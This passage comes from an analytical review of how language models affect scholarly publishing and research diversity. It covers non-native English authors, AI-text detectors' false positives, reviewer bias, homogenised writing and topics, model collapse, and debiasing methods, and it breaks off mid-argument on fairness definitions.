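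Other, weaker evidence points the same way. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) analysed over two million biomedical papers and found that AI use grew more among corresponding authors with fewer publications and citations, and among authors at lower-ranked institutions. The gap in output between English-speaking and other countries was also somewhat narrower among authors whose use had grown most. Part of the link between use and output may be an artefact, because the team measured each author's use by their paper with the most AI-written text, and authors who write more papers have more chances of a high maximum.

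Cohen, Davidovitch and colleagues (2026) studied all 109,393 research articles that *PLOS ONE* published from 2019 to 2025. After 2022, articles by authors in Africa grew 14.8% longer and those by native English speakers grew 5.3% longer. The gap in length between articles by native and non-native speakers shrank by 39%. Length is a poor measure of quality, but an author who struggles with English may leave out explanations, so some of the extra text could be useful.

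### Polished prose as a sign of quality

Editors have long treated good writing as a rough sign of careful research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* tested whether it still is, using a formula that rates prose as more complex when its sentences and words are longer. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among preprints without signs of language model use, but with a lower chance among preprints that showed such signs. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR 2024.

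The team concludes that the complex language models produce often disguises weak research. That is plausible, but they measured quality by what editors and reviewers accepted. If reviewers mark down prose that sounds like ChatGPT, the relationship between complex language and acceptance could reverse even where the research is equally good.

Suppose, though, that polished prose no longer indicates sound research. Say half of all submissions are sound and, before language models, 80% of the sound papers and 40% of the weak ones were well written. An editor who looked only at the prose would have given a well-written paper a 67% chance of being sound and a badly written one 25%. Once a model has polished every paper, the editor would give each a 50% chance. This makes authors with sound research and poor English much better off, but the editor can no longer use the prose to help identify sound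 papers.

The team worries that editors will then rely more on an author's pedigree and institution. If 60% of papers from famous universities are sound and 40% of those from other universities are, our author at an obscure university falls back from 50% to 40%, which is still better than 25%. But her colleague at the same university, who always wrote excellent English, drops from 67% to 40%. A Nigerian scholar educated in English could easily be in the colleague's position.

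### Citations in the East and the West

Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?*, examined more than 230,000 computer science articles from 2021 to early 2025. They concluded that authors in the "Global East" adopted AI writing tools more aggressively, while Western authors gained more citations per unit of adoption. The comparison is between East and West, though people sometimes retell it as a finding about the Global South. Asia accounts for most of the Eastern change.

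The paper's figures offer little support for either half of that conclusion. Khan and colleagues scored each text with Binoculars, a program that uses two language models to estimate how human the writing looks. The scores averaged 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.059. After ChatGPT's release, they fell by 0.0038 in the East and 0.0025 in the West. Both drops are well under a tenth of a standard deviation, and a difference this large between them would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

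The paper's text also lists Asia and North America as the regions with the largest falls, but in its regression table Africa's scores fell most, by 0.0163. Asia's fell by 0.0021, and North America's hardly changed. If the scores do measure adoption, the change was greatest in Africa, which had few papers to begin with.

Articles that looked less human-written received more citations. The statistical model estimates this effect separately for each region and period, and the table converts its coefficients into the extra citations associated with a text that looks one standard deviation less human-written.

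| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern authors | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| Western authors | 11.2% | 8.4% |

Western authors had the larger advantage before ChatGPT existed, but the difference had almost disappeared afterwards. This convergence could be due to chance (p = 0.134), so the data don't rule out a continuing Western advantage, but they provide little evidence of one. The effects are also tiny. The average shift in style would bring an Eastern author about 0.5% more citations and a Western author about 0.3%.

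Khan and colleagues also report that Western authors receive more citations overall, with a coefficient of 1.13. In a model like theirs, that number describes an article with a human-likeness score of zero. Unless the team recentred the scores first, the Western advantage before ChatGPT at the average score of 0.99 was

$$1.13 - 1.181 \times 0.99 \approx -0.04,$$

or practically nothing. The model also adjusts for journal rank and the author's citation record, though, which could conceal a good deal of real advantage.

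Prestigious journals published slightly more human-looking articles than lower-ranked journals did. Khan and colleagues read this as a preference among editors, but researchers who write weaker papers may use models more.

Khan and colleagues' map of which countries cite which is probably better evidence about recognition. China's visibility rose and that of the United States slipped, yet countries became more inclined to cite within their own region. Only 3 of 25 peripheral countries moved into a more densely connected part of the network. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that most of this continues a trend that began long before ChatGPT.

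### Detectors that mistake people for models

Universities and journals use AI detectors to find AI-written text, but the detectors can also flag work by people who never used AI. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The detectors wrongly classed more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

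The likely cause is *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Models tend to write predictable text, and so do people with a limited vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT improve the students' word choices, the detectors flagged far fewer essays as AI-written.

These results are old, and a research paper is much longer than a test essay. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin replied that its detector's false positives differed between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Turnitin sells the detector, so it has an interest in that answer, but the claim is consistent with how detectors work, since a longer text gives them more evidence.

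Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran a much larger test on academic writing. They took 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers from Wordvice, an editing company where one of them works, and ran 13 publicly available detectors on both the originals and the versions its human editors had corrected. The table gives false positives for six of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

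| Detector | Originals flagged as AI | Edited versions flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An honest author's risk of being falsely accused of using AI depends almost entirely on which detector a journal uses. Out of 1,000 human-written manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT would wrongly flag about 252 and DetectLLM-LRR two. Editing by a native speaker lowered the risk with MAGE but raised it with Fast-DetectGPT, so authors can't know how to revise to avoid being flagged.

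The test doesn't show bias against non-native speakers, because it included no manuscripts by native speakers, which the detectors might have flagged just as often. The detectors were research programs run with their standard settings. Commercial detectors may do better, as Pangram's did on ICLR's reviews from 2022.

Better detectors would solve only part of the problem. Second-language writers use models about twice as often as native speakers, so if a journal treats any trace of AI as suspicious, even a perfectly accurate detector would flag them about twice as often. Many of those flagged would have used the model only to correct their English, which journals commonly allow. Such a policy looks more like indirect discrimination than false positives do, because its unequal effect doesn't depend on detector errors.

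### How reviewers read the prose

Reviewers also guess who wrote a paper, and they were guessing authors' language background long before ChatGPT. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) analysed 76,453 reviews of 20,827 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2024, all by reviewers who could not see the authors' names. Papers with more authors in countries where English is less widely spoken got lower ratings, more criticism of their writing and less praise for it. This held after Lepp and Smith adjusted for the reviewers' comments on other qualities, such as novelty and accuracy.

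Some of the criticism was presumably deserved. An academic named Mu makes a sensible distinction in Times Higher Education's *‘Linguistic snobbery’ in peer review ‘hurts new researchers’*. He expects scholars to write grammatically and welcomes advice on clarity, but he objects to reviewers who demean work for not fitting the dominant academic style. Lepp and Smith's statistics can't separate these two kinds of comment.

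After ChatGPT's release the gaps narrowed a little, but for most groups the change was too small to distinguish from chance. If poor English had been the only cause, ChatGPT should have nearly eliminated the gaps. Reviewers did stop rating authors in China more harshly than others. That is the best sign in these data that models help, although the quality of submissions from China may also have risen.

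To find out why so little had changed, Lepp interviewed 14 people who had taken part in the conference, 13 of whom had a first language other than English. Several described how missing plurals and wrong tenses suggested a non-native author, which in turn suggested weaker science. Once ChatGPT had removed these errors, some reviewers took flowery language and words like "delve" as the new sign of a non-native author. One said that papers in "GPT-style" left a negative impression. Another admitted that signs of AI made her trust a paper less, then laughed uncomfortably when she recalled that she had just said the same about grammatical mistakes.

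Authors knew this and edited their text again to remove traces of ChatGPT. One reviewer from China said he graded papers more harshly when he thought the authors were based there, and avoided certain phrases in his own papers so that nobody would guess where he was from.

Fourteen volunteers can't show how common such reasoning is, and people who feel strongly about language were probably more likely to volunteer. But such reasoning would explain why correcting the grammar hasn't closed the gap. The reviewers are prejudiced, and the use of a model has only given them a new clue to act on. This could also be another explanation for the reversal at ICLR in 2024, where assisted papers with complex prose scored badly.

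### The pull towards Western prose

Models can also change what people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for leave. About half, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

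The researchers measured how similar the essays were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average similarity between Indians' and Americans' essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

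Two people who accept the same suggestions will write more alike, whatever the style. To find out which group moved more towards the other's style, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had suggestions in one country with writers who had none in the other. Indians moved towards Americans' unaided style more than Americans moved towards Indians', though both effects were small. Grammar didn't explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

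Essays written with AI suggestions lost cultural detail. One Indian participant, writing without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family at Diwali. Another, who had suggestions, described family gatherings, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth", which could equally describe Christmas.

The paper's claim that Americans benefited more is weaker. Indians finished 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Indians gained less from each suggestion but accepted more of them.

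Research prose is converging too, although a methods section has less cultural detail to lose than an essay on Diwali, and an author who asks a chatbot to correct her draft has more control than someone accepting suggested text as she types. *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science* (2025) compared 5.65 million articles with a benchmark of papers by authors in the United States. Since 2022, papers from countries where English isn't the main language have moved closer to that benchmark, most of all where the local language is very different from English, according to Science|Business' *A study suggests AI is helping non-native English speakers write better papers*. The original study's title describes this as equalising, but Agarwal and colleagues would call much the same change homogenisation.

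### Publication, recognition and a style of one's own

Models make it easier to produce a publishable manuscript, especially for people who previously had to work hardest to write one. How much this improves their access to journals depends on how many papers the journals accept. Suppose second-language and native authors each submit 100 papers, and everyone then adopts a model with the gains measured on SSRN. Submissions rise to 189 and 146, so the second-language authors' share goes from 50% to 56%. If journals accept no more papers than before and treat both groups alike, the 89% gain in output becomes a gain of about 13% in publications. That is still an improvement, but everyone faces a longer queue of submissions.

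The growing number of submissions may hurt some second-language writers. Castellacci and colleagues describe a simulation by Jiang in which early adopters of generative AI gain at first, but acceptance rates then fall for everyone as submissions increase. Junior academics at less prestigious institutions suffer most. A junior researcher in Dhaka may therefore write better English with a language model's help but still find it harder to get published because of the increased competition.

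There is much less evidence that models change who gets recognised after publication. Khan and colleagues' regressions show neither a lasting Western advantage nor an Eastern breakthrough. Recognition also depends on personal contacts, which a model can't supply and may reduce. Some of Lepp and Smith's interviewees said senior colleagues used to help rewrite their papers but now gave only general comments, leaving the language to ChatGPT. No interviewee said the tool had led to more collaboration across languages.

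Freedom to write differently is the hardest of the three to weigh, because many authors would gladly give it up for a publication. A chemist loses little if her account of an experiment reads like everyone else's. An ethnographer or a philosopher loses more, since word choice can be part of the argument. But these writers had to conform to English-language journals before ChatGPT too, at greater expense, so their fair complaint is that the cheaper tool offers mainly one style.

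Models could in principle reduce the need to write in English, since they translate out of it as easily as into it. Lepp and Sarin argued in 2024 that conferences should pay for translation in both directions, that review platforms should accept translated papers, and that the burden of change shouldn't fall on people already disadvantaged by English. None of Lepp and Smith's interviewees used ChatGPT to translate their work out of English, and some laughed at the idea. One admitted to assuming that research in any other language was of lower quality. The same person had once done a project in Spanish and doubted that anyone, including their advisers, had read the Spanish version.

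## Whether research narrows as AI use spreads

If models favour the same papers and push prose towards one style, they might also steer researchers towards the same questions. Research would then become narrower, and researchers might neglect the subjects and methods of some groups more than those of others.

### Four roles and an illusion

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argued that AI tools could narrow research without scientists noticing. They reviewed scientists' writing about the promise of AI and found four roles that people imagine for it. Tali Otmani links each role to a risk.

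| Role | What scientists hope AI will do | Risk, according to Tali Otmani |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Search and summarise the literature, and propose hypotheses | Neglects work that is poorly indexed, not in English or not text |
| Surrogate | Stand in for data that are hard to collect, including human participants | Repeats the biases of over-represented populations |
| Quant | Analyse data too large or complex for people | Replaces a discipline's theories with calculation |
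| Arbiter | Review papers and predict which findings will replicate | Judges quality only by criteria a system can assess |

Messeri and Crockett compare this narrowing of research to a monoculture, in which a farmer grows a single crop for efficiency and can lose all of it to one pest. Research that suits AI becomes easier to do, so more people do it. Scientists may then fall for an "illusion of exploratory breadth", believing they are testing every hypothesis when they are testing only the ones their tools can handle.

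Suppose a research group wants to know why people in care homes become lonely. It uses an AI model and a survey archive to test 200 hypotheses in a week, on factors such as income, hearing loss and family visits. In one home, residents avoid the common room because the staff hold their shift meetings there. The surveys didn't cover this, so none of the hypotheses includes it, and someone would have had to spend time in the home to notice it. But after testing so many hypotheses, the group could easily think it had covered the subject.

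On this account, researchers lose out when their questions depend on context and nuance, which quantification tends to strip out. Such questions are most common in the human sciences. Tali Otmani argues that non-Western approaches and research on marginalised populations also lose out. Messeri and Crockett also fear a monoculture of *knowers*, in which one supposedly neutral tool takes over work that people with different lives used to do. They cite evidence that scientists' choice of topics is correlated with their race and gender, so losing some of these scientists could also narrow the range of topics studied.

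They support all this with psychology experiments and a precedent, but they don't measure narrowing itself. In the experiments, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated how much they themselves knew. The precedent is that when online studies became popular in social science, researchers relied more on questionnaires, which are easy to put online, and less on observing behaviour. This second example is more useful because a cheap tool changed what researchers studied without anyone deciding to drop the alternatives.

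AI can also help neglected methods, though. Transcribing and coding interviews takes months, and a language model can do much of that work, so qualitative researchers might gain more from AI than chemists do. Messeri and Crockett would probably reply that this turns interviews into one more kind of quantitative data, but that depends on whether the researcher still reads the transcripts.

### Forty-one million papers

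*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether AI narrows research. The final version, which *Nature* published in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A classifier applied to the titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, that used AI in the research.

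Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Much of this gap probably existed before they started using AI. When Hao and colleagues matched scientists with similar early careers, those who adopted AI in their third year had 24% more annual citations by their tenth year than those who never adopted it, and published 10% more papers.

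The gains were also unequal. Scientists who adopted AI were less likely to leave academia, but the difference was much smaller in Africa and South America than in North America and the Asia-Pacific region. It was also smaller for women than for men, and for Black researchers than for white or Asian ones. The team inferred gender and ethnicity from names and calls these findings preliminary.

To measure the range of topics, the team used a model that turns each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The "knowledge extent" of a set of papers is the distance from its centre to its most remote member,

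$$\text{KE} = \max_{i} \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{c} \rVert,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the position of paper $i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ is the average position. The team drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field, compared their extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests crowds of people working on a popular result without much contact.

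Hao and colleagues found that AI papers are less spread out across topics than other papers. They conclude that adopting AI shrinks the range of topics that science studies by 4.63%, but this doesn't follow from their comparison. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to everything else, science as a whole would cover at least as wide a range as before. The range narrows only if AI work displaces work on other subjects, and with AI in 0.75% of papers, any displacement so far must have been small.

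Part of the 4.63% may also come from the shared method. Abstracts that mention neural networks are similar in that respect, even if one paper is about glaciers and another about livers. Papers that use mass spectrometry might cluster in the same way, and comparing AI papers with them would show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

Hao and colleagues also found that topics whose papers mention data and datasets more often have a larger share of papers that use AI, and this result is harder to explain away. The correlation rose from 0.24 in the era of classic machine learning to 0.36 with deep learning and 0.43 since 2023. The share of AI papers had almost no correlation with a topic's earlier citations or its funding. This supports Messeri and Crockett's idea that tools draw researchers to questions that suit those tools. A disease with a million digitised scans would attract more AI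 research than one that rural clinics record on paper.

The study provides much less evidence about language models. Most of the AI it covers is older techniques, such as programs that classify images, and it counts only AI used as a research method. A geologist who asked ChatGPT for ideas and then did ordinary fieldwork would count as a non-user. The team repeated the analysis on 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and got similar but weaker results, though with the same definition of AI use. The study also left out sociology, psychology and history, where Messeri and Crockett expect the greatest harm.

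The mechanism may not apply to language models either. An image classifier needs thousands of labelled images of the thing it classifies, but a language model can discuss a disease that has no dataset. It could therefore make data-poor topics easier to study, if its training corpus contains something useful about them.

### Whether models keep having the same ideas

The worry about language models is that they give everyone the same suggestions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote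 that time is a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same request will look similar whatever ideas they contain. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Neither team put the same questions to people, who might also choose the river quite often.

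But the critics' own data show how strong the repetition can be. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and of the 617 answers that used a single comparison, 85% compared time to a river. Most of the eleven other topics they had chosen in advance produced more variety, and so did rewording the request. Rewording makes the problem easier to fix, but only for users who know that other users tend to get the same first answer.

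The same could happen with research ideas, though generating ideas and hypotheses made up only about 7% of research requests to ChatGPT in June and July 2026, according to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026). But a single request can determine three years of work. Models also share mistakes. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding by Song and colleagues that the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. A chemist who checks one model's idea with another therefore gets a less independent second opinion than she might think.

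Grant proposals can show whether this affects what people plan to study. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, examined all public awards from two American funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and confidential proposals from two large universities. They used word choice to estimate how much of each abstract a model had written, and measured how much each project differed from those the same agency had funded the year before.

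Projects with more model-written text were more similar to recent awards. When the team ranked all projects from least to most distinctive, a project with fairly high model use (the 75th percentile) ranked about five percentile points lower than one with low use (the 25th) at the NSF, and about four points lower at the NIH. The team compared each investigator's projects with the same investigator's other projects, so the difference isn't explained by timid researchers using models more. It also doesn't seem to be only a matter of style, because having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 hardly changed how distinctive they were.

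Cause and effect could still run the other way, since an investigator may let a model draft her routine renewal but write the risky proposal herself. At the NIH, proposals with high model use were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded, while at the NSF there was no detectable difference. If models do make proposals more similar to past awards and those proposals are then funded, the next year's awards will be more alike, and a subject that the agency has never funded will seem even more unusual.

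### Published research since 2022

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found no sign of a general narrowing in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they drew random pairs of papers from a discipline and measured how much the technical terms in each pair overlapped. The average overlap stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it rose, but it had been rising almost steadily since 2015, and the rise has slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences it seemed to rise sharply after 2022, but most of that rise disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases, such as those in licences and statements of author contributions.

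Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) report a less comforting result in *More of the same?*. They compared each of about 26,000 papers in eight fields with a sample of 3,000 papers from the preceding five years, looking for passages with nearly the same meaning. Such passages made up 0.43% of the text in 2015 to 2020 and 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers contained at least one. The number of matched passages that made essentially the same scientific point rose to more than five times its earlier annual average.

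These results are compatible. If a hundred people are scattered around a hall and twenty of them pair off, the average distance between two people hardly changes, but those twenty now have someone right beside them. Bekkerman and colleagues measured the average distance, and Doron-Arad and Mossel measured something closer to the distance to the nearest neighbor.

Language models can't have started the rise in matching passages, because it began in 2021, before ChatGPT. They may have sped it up, which Doron-Arad and Mossel consider plausible but don't claim to have shown. Even in 2025, almost 99% of the text had no match. But only 5.3% of the matched pairs of papers had a detectable citation between them. When a later paper repeats an earlier point without citing it, the earlier author gets no recognition, and obscure authors are probably the easiest to overlook.

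Individual scientists have broadened their work. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 mainly biomedical scientists. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field new to them, up from 30.4%.

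Scientists moving into new subjects wouldn't alone make research more varied. If every biologist took up the same kind of engineering, their work would become more alike even as each one's record broadened. But Zheng and colleagues also found that papers had spread more evenly over about 3,000 topics. Scientists from low- and middle-income countries where English isn't the main language moved furthest from their earlier work, a result probably driven by authors in China. A model that discriminated against these scientists by confining them to familiar subjects should have had the opposite effect.

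Authors whose papers showed more signs of AI writing explored more, and the gap widened after 2022. But they already explored more before ChatGPT existed, so the study can't establish how much the models contributed. A model may help a biologist read her first engineering papers, or adventurous biologists may try new software sooner.

Individual papers that use AI as a research method can also be unusual. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scored over a million publications on a combined measure of novelty and citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to score in the top tenth. Some of that advantage may reflect popularity, because the score includes citations and AI papers attract more of them. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining known ideas in new ways, while those that adapted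 AI to a particular problem introduced more new terms. AI papers could each be novel and still cluster on the same data-rich subjects.

Averages over whole disciplines are a poor way to detect the decline of small research communities. A subject with 1% of a discipline's papers appears in only about 2% of random pairs, so it could vanish and the average distance between papers would barely change. Bekkerman and colleagues' data also include no sociology or history. The published record therefore provides evidence against a sudden narrowing of the natural and medical sciences, but very little evidence about ethnography, participatory research or scholarship in Indonesian. To find out whether these are declining, someone would have to count their papers year by year.

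### When models learn from models

Research could also narrow more slowly through the training corpus. Castellacci and colleagues describe a loop in which models reproduce the patterns of existing papers, researchers publish the results, and the next models train on those papers. No single researcher would notice, since each use of the model seems harmless. Alemohammad and colleagues imitated part of this loop with repeated rounds of citation, but they never retrained the models.

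Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models can get worse when each is trained on the previous one's writing, which they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. Each later model predicted real articles worse than the first had. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

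Rare things disappear first, and simple sampling is enough to explain it. Suppose one text in 1,000 takes some unusual view, and a model with no bias at all writes 1,000 texts for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the view is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A model trained only on texts that an earlier model generated can't learn a view missing from those texts, and neither can later models trained the same way. Common views are very unlikely to be lost like this.

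The main dispute is over the experiment's assumption that nearly all the original data disappear. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the real text in each round, the damage was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models became steadily worse when the data were replaced in every generation. Accumulating the data, so that each model trains on the real data plus everything earlier models have produced, prevented this for small language models and for models that generate images and molecular structures.

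They also proved it for a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With replacement, the error from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large as after one. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, and the error is multiplied by

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

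however many generations follow.

Dohmatob and colleagues were less optimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025). In their analysis, a model can stop improving as its training set grows if as little as 1% of that set is synthetic. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result because the two teams define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser's team asked whether errors grow without limit, while Dohmatob's asked whether more data keep reducing them, so a model's errors could stay bounded but stop falling.

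Tali Otmani cites both teams as evidence of a vicious circle in which biased models write text that makes later models more biased, but neither paper establishes this. She credits Gerstgrasser and colleagues with documenting a progressive loss of variety, but they found deterioration when synthetic data replaced real data, and their main result is that keeping the real data prevents it. She credits Dohmatob and colleagues with documenting loops that amplify stereotypes, but they studied prediction error. The circle she describes is still possible, and a small calculation shows what it would require.

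Suppose 10% of the texts in a corpus take a minority view of some question and the rest take the majority view. A model that copied these shares exactly would do no harm on average. But suppose it exaggerates the majority, so that a view with share $p$ in the corpus appears in its output with share

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

When a model chooses between two options at a sampling temperature of 0.5, a minority view with probability $p = 0.10$ appears with probability 0.012, or in about one answer in 82. Suppose model text makes up 30% of the next corpus. What happens after that depends on whether the other 70% copies the old corpus or is new writing by people who still take the minority view 10% of the time.

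| Round of training | Minority share if the other 70% copies the old corpus | Minority share if the other 70% is new human text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 7.2% |

The first round is the same in both cases, because the old corpus and the new human text both contain the view 10% of the time. After that, copying carries each loss into the next round, so the view loses about 30% of its remaining share every time. With new human text, the view keeps at least 70% of its original share even if the model never mentions it. It still loses more than a quarter of that share, but almost all of the loss happens in the first round.

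The view's share would fall even if every old text were kept. A corpus that retains every old text and adds model text until model text makes up 30% of the total gives exactly the figures in the middle column. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof concerns random errors, which partly cancel out as data accumulate, whereas this model errs in the same direction every time. A search could still find the old texts, but they would be an ever smaller part of what a model learns from.

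Loss therefore compounds when models exaggerate the majority and people stop supplying the minority view independently. Developers can influence the first condition through sampling and post-training. The second depends on researchers and is becoming harder to check, because most new biomedical papers already show traces of a model. If an author used a model only to correct her English, her paper still contributes her own view and belongs in the right-hand column. If she also took her question and interpretation from the model, the paper belongs with the model's 30%.

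## Why technical corrections are judged insufficient

When an audit finds that a model favours famous universities or keeps naming the same scholars, its developer can be asked to fix it. Several writers doubt that such fixes could ever be enough, though they mean different things by this, and some support the claim much better than others.

Hacker and colleagues call debiasing "never a neutral technical fix", because anyone who corrects a model has to decide what it should produce instead. They think generated text is especially hard to correct. A developer can use a formula to convert a biased score into a fairer one, but no formula does this for a paragraph, and the model will word its next answer to the same question differently. They conclude that technical strategies "will only get us so far" without changes in regulation, though they still describe further training on small, carefully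 chosen sets of text as promising.

Tali Otmani states that purely technical corrections are insufficient because generative discrimination comes from how algorithms work, not from anyone's intentions. This inference is weak, since a fault in an algorithm, unlike a reviewer's prejudice, is the kind of thing a technical correction might fix. Her source is Cukurova and Miao's *AI competency framework for teachers*, published by UNESCO in 2024. The framework sets out fifteen competencies for teachers, in areas such as ethics and teaching methods, but doesn't test any way of correcting a model. As guidance, it lends her claim some authority, but it doesn't provide evidence for it.

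The sociologist Mike Zajko (2025) makes a fuller argument in *Autocompleting inequality*. He describes post-training as a way of ordering society, because a company's instructions to the people who rate answers help determine which inequalities its model reproduces and which it suppresses. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ran to 16 pages. Such instructions never cover every case, so raters learn to guess what the company would want. In Zajko's view, companies most want to avoid scandals that would hurt sales.

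### The case for repairing the model

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan took the opposite view in a 2019 *New York Times* article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, which compared two studies he had worked on. In one, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers almost 5,000 fictitious CVs, and those with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls. They couldn't find out what the employers had been thinking, let alone change it.

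The other study examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, and the bias fell by 84%.

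Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) made the legal version of this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. A court reviewing a person's decision has to guess at motives the person may not know or admit, whereas investigators can examine an algorithm's data and the goal its designers chose, then run it again with a changed input. They stressed that this works only if the law makes companies keep those records and open them to inspection.

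Peer review suits the argument well because Howell and colleagues could question GPT-4o mini about the same ten manuscripts hundreds of thousands of times, far more than any human editor would tolerate. But a general language model is harder to repair than the hospital software, because developers can't fix it by replacing a single badly chosen quantity.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several models which job applicants to interview. Earlier experiments had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate could remove its bias. This stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company description or an instruction to accept only the best tenth of applicants. Interview rates for different groups then differed by up to 12%. They also found a repair that works inside the model.

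Their solution was to edit the numbers a model computes as it reads. At each stage of processing, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point $\mathbf{h}$ in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts about men and texts about women lie, on average, in slightly different places, and the line between the two averages gives a "gender direction" $\mathbf{v}$ (scaled to length 1). The edit replaces the text's position along that direction with a fixed neutral value $b$:

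$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v} + b\,\mathbf{v}$$

If men's CVs averaged 3 along the gender direction and women's averaged 1, the edit would set every CV to 2 along that direction and leave the rest of the representation unchanged. The edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1%, and they never exceeded 2.5%. The models remained about as capable as before.

A journal that ran an open model could look for a direction that tracks a university's prestige and neutralise it in the same way. It couldn't do this with the closed models behind most chatbots, because only the companies can access their internal numbers. The method also suits only traits that should make no difference to the review. Without information about whether a study used interviews or a randomised trial, a model couldn't review either kind properly.

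### Agreeing on a target

Once the researchers had explained the fault in the hospital software, hardly anyone could have defended it. Other corrections force a choice between definitions of fairness that can't all hold at once. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova demonstrated one such conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which concerned predictions of reoffending. Her formula applies equally to a model that recommends papers for acceptance, if we assume that every paper is either sound or unsound:

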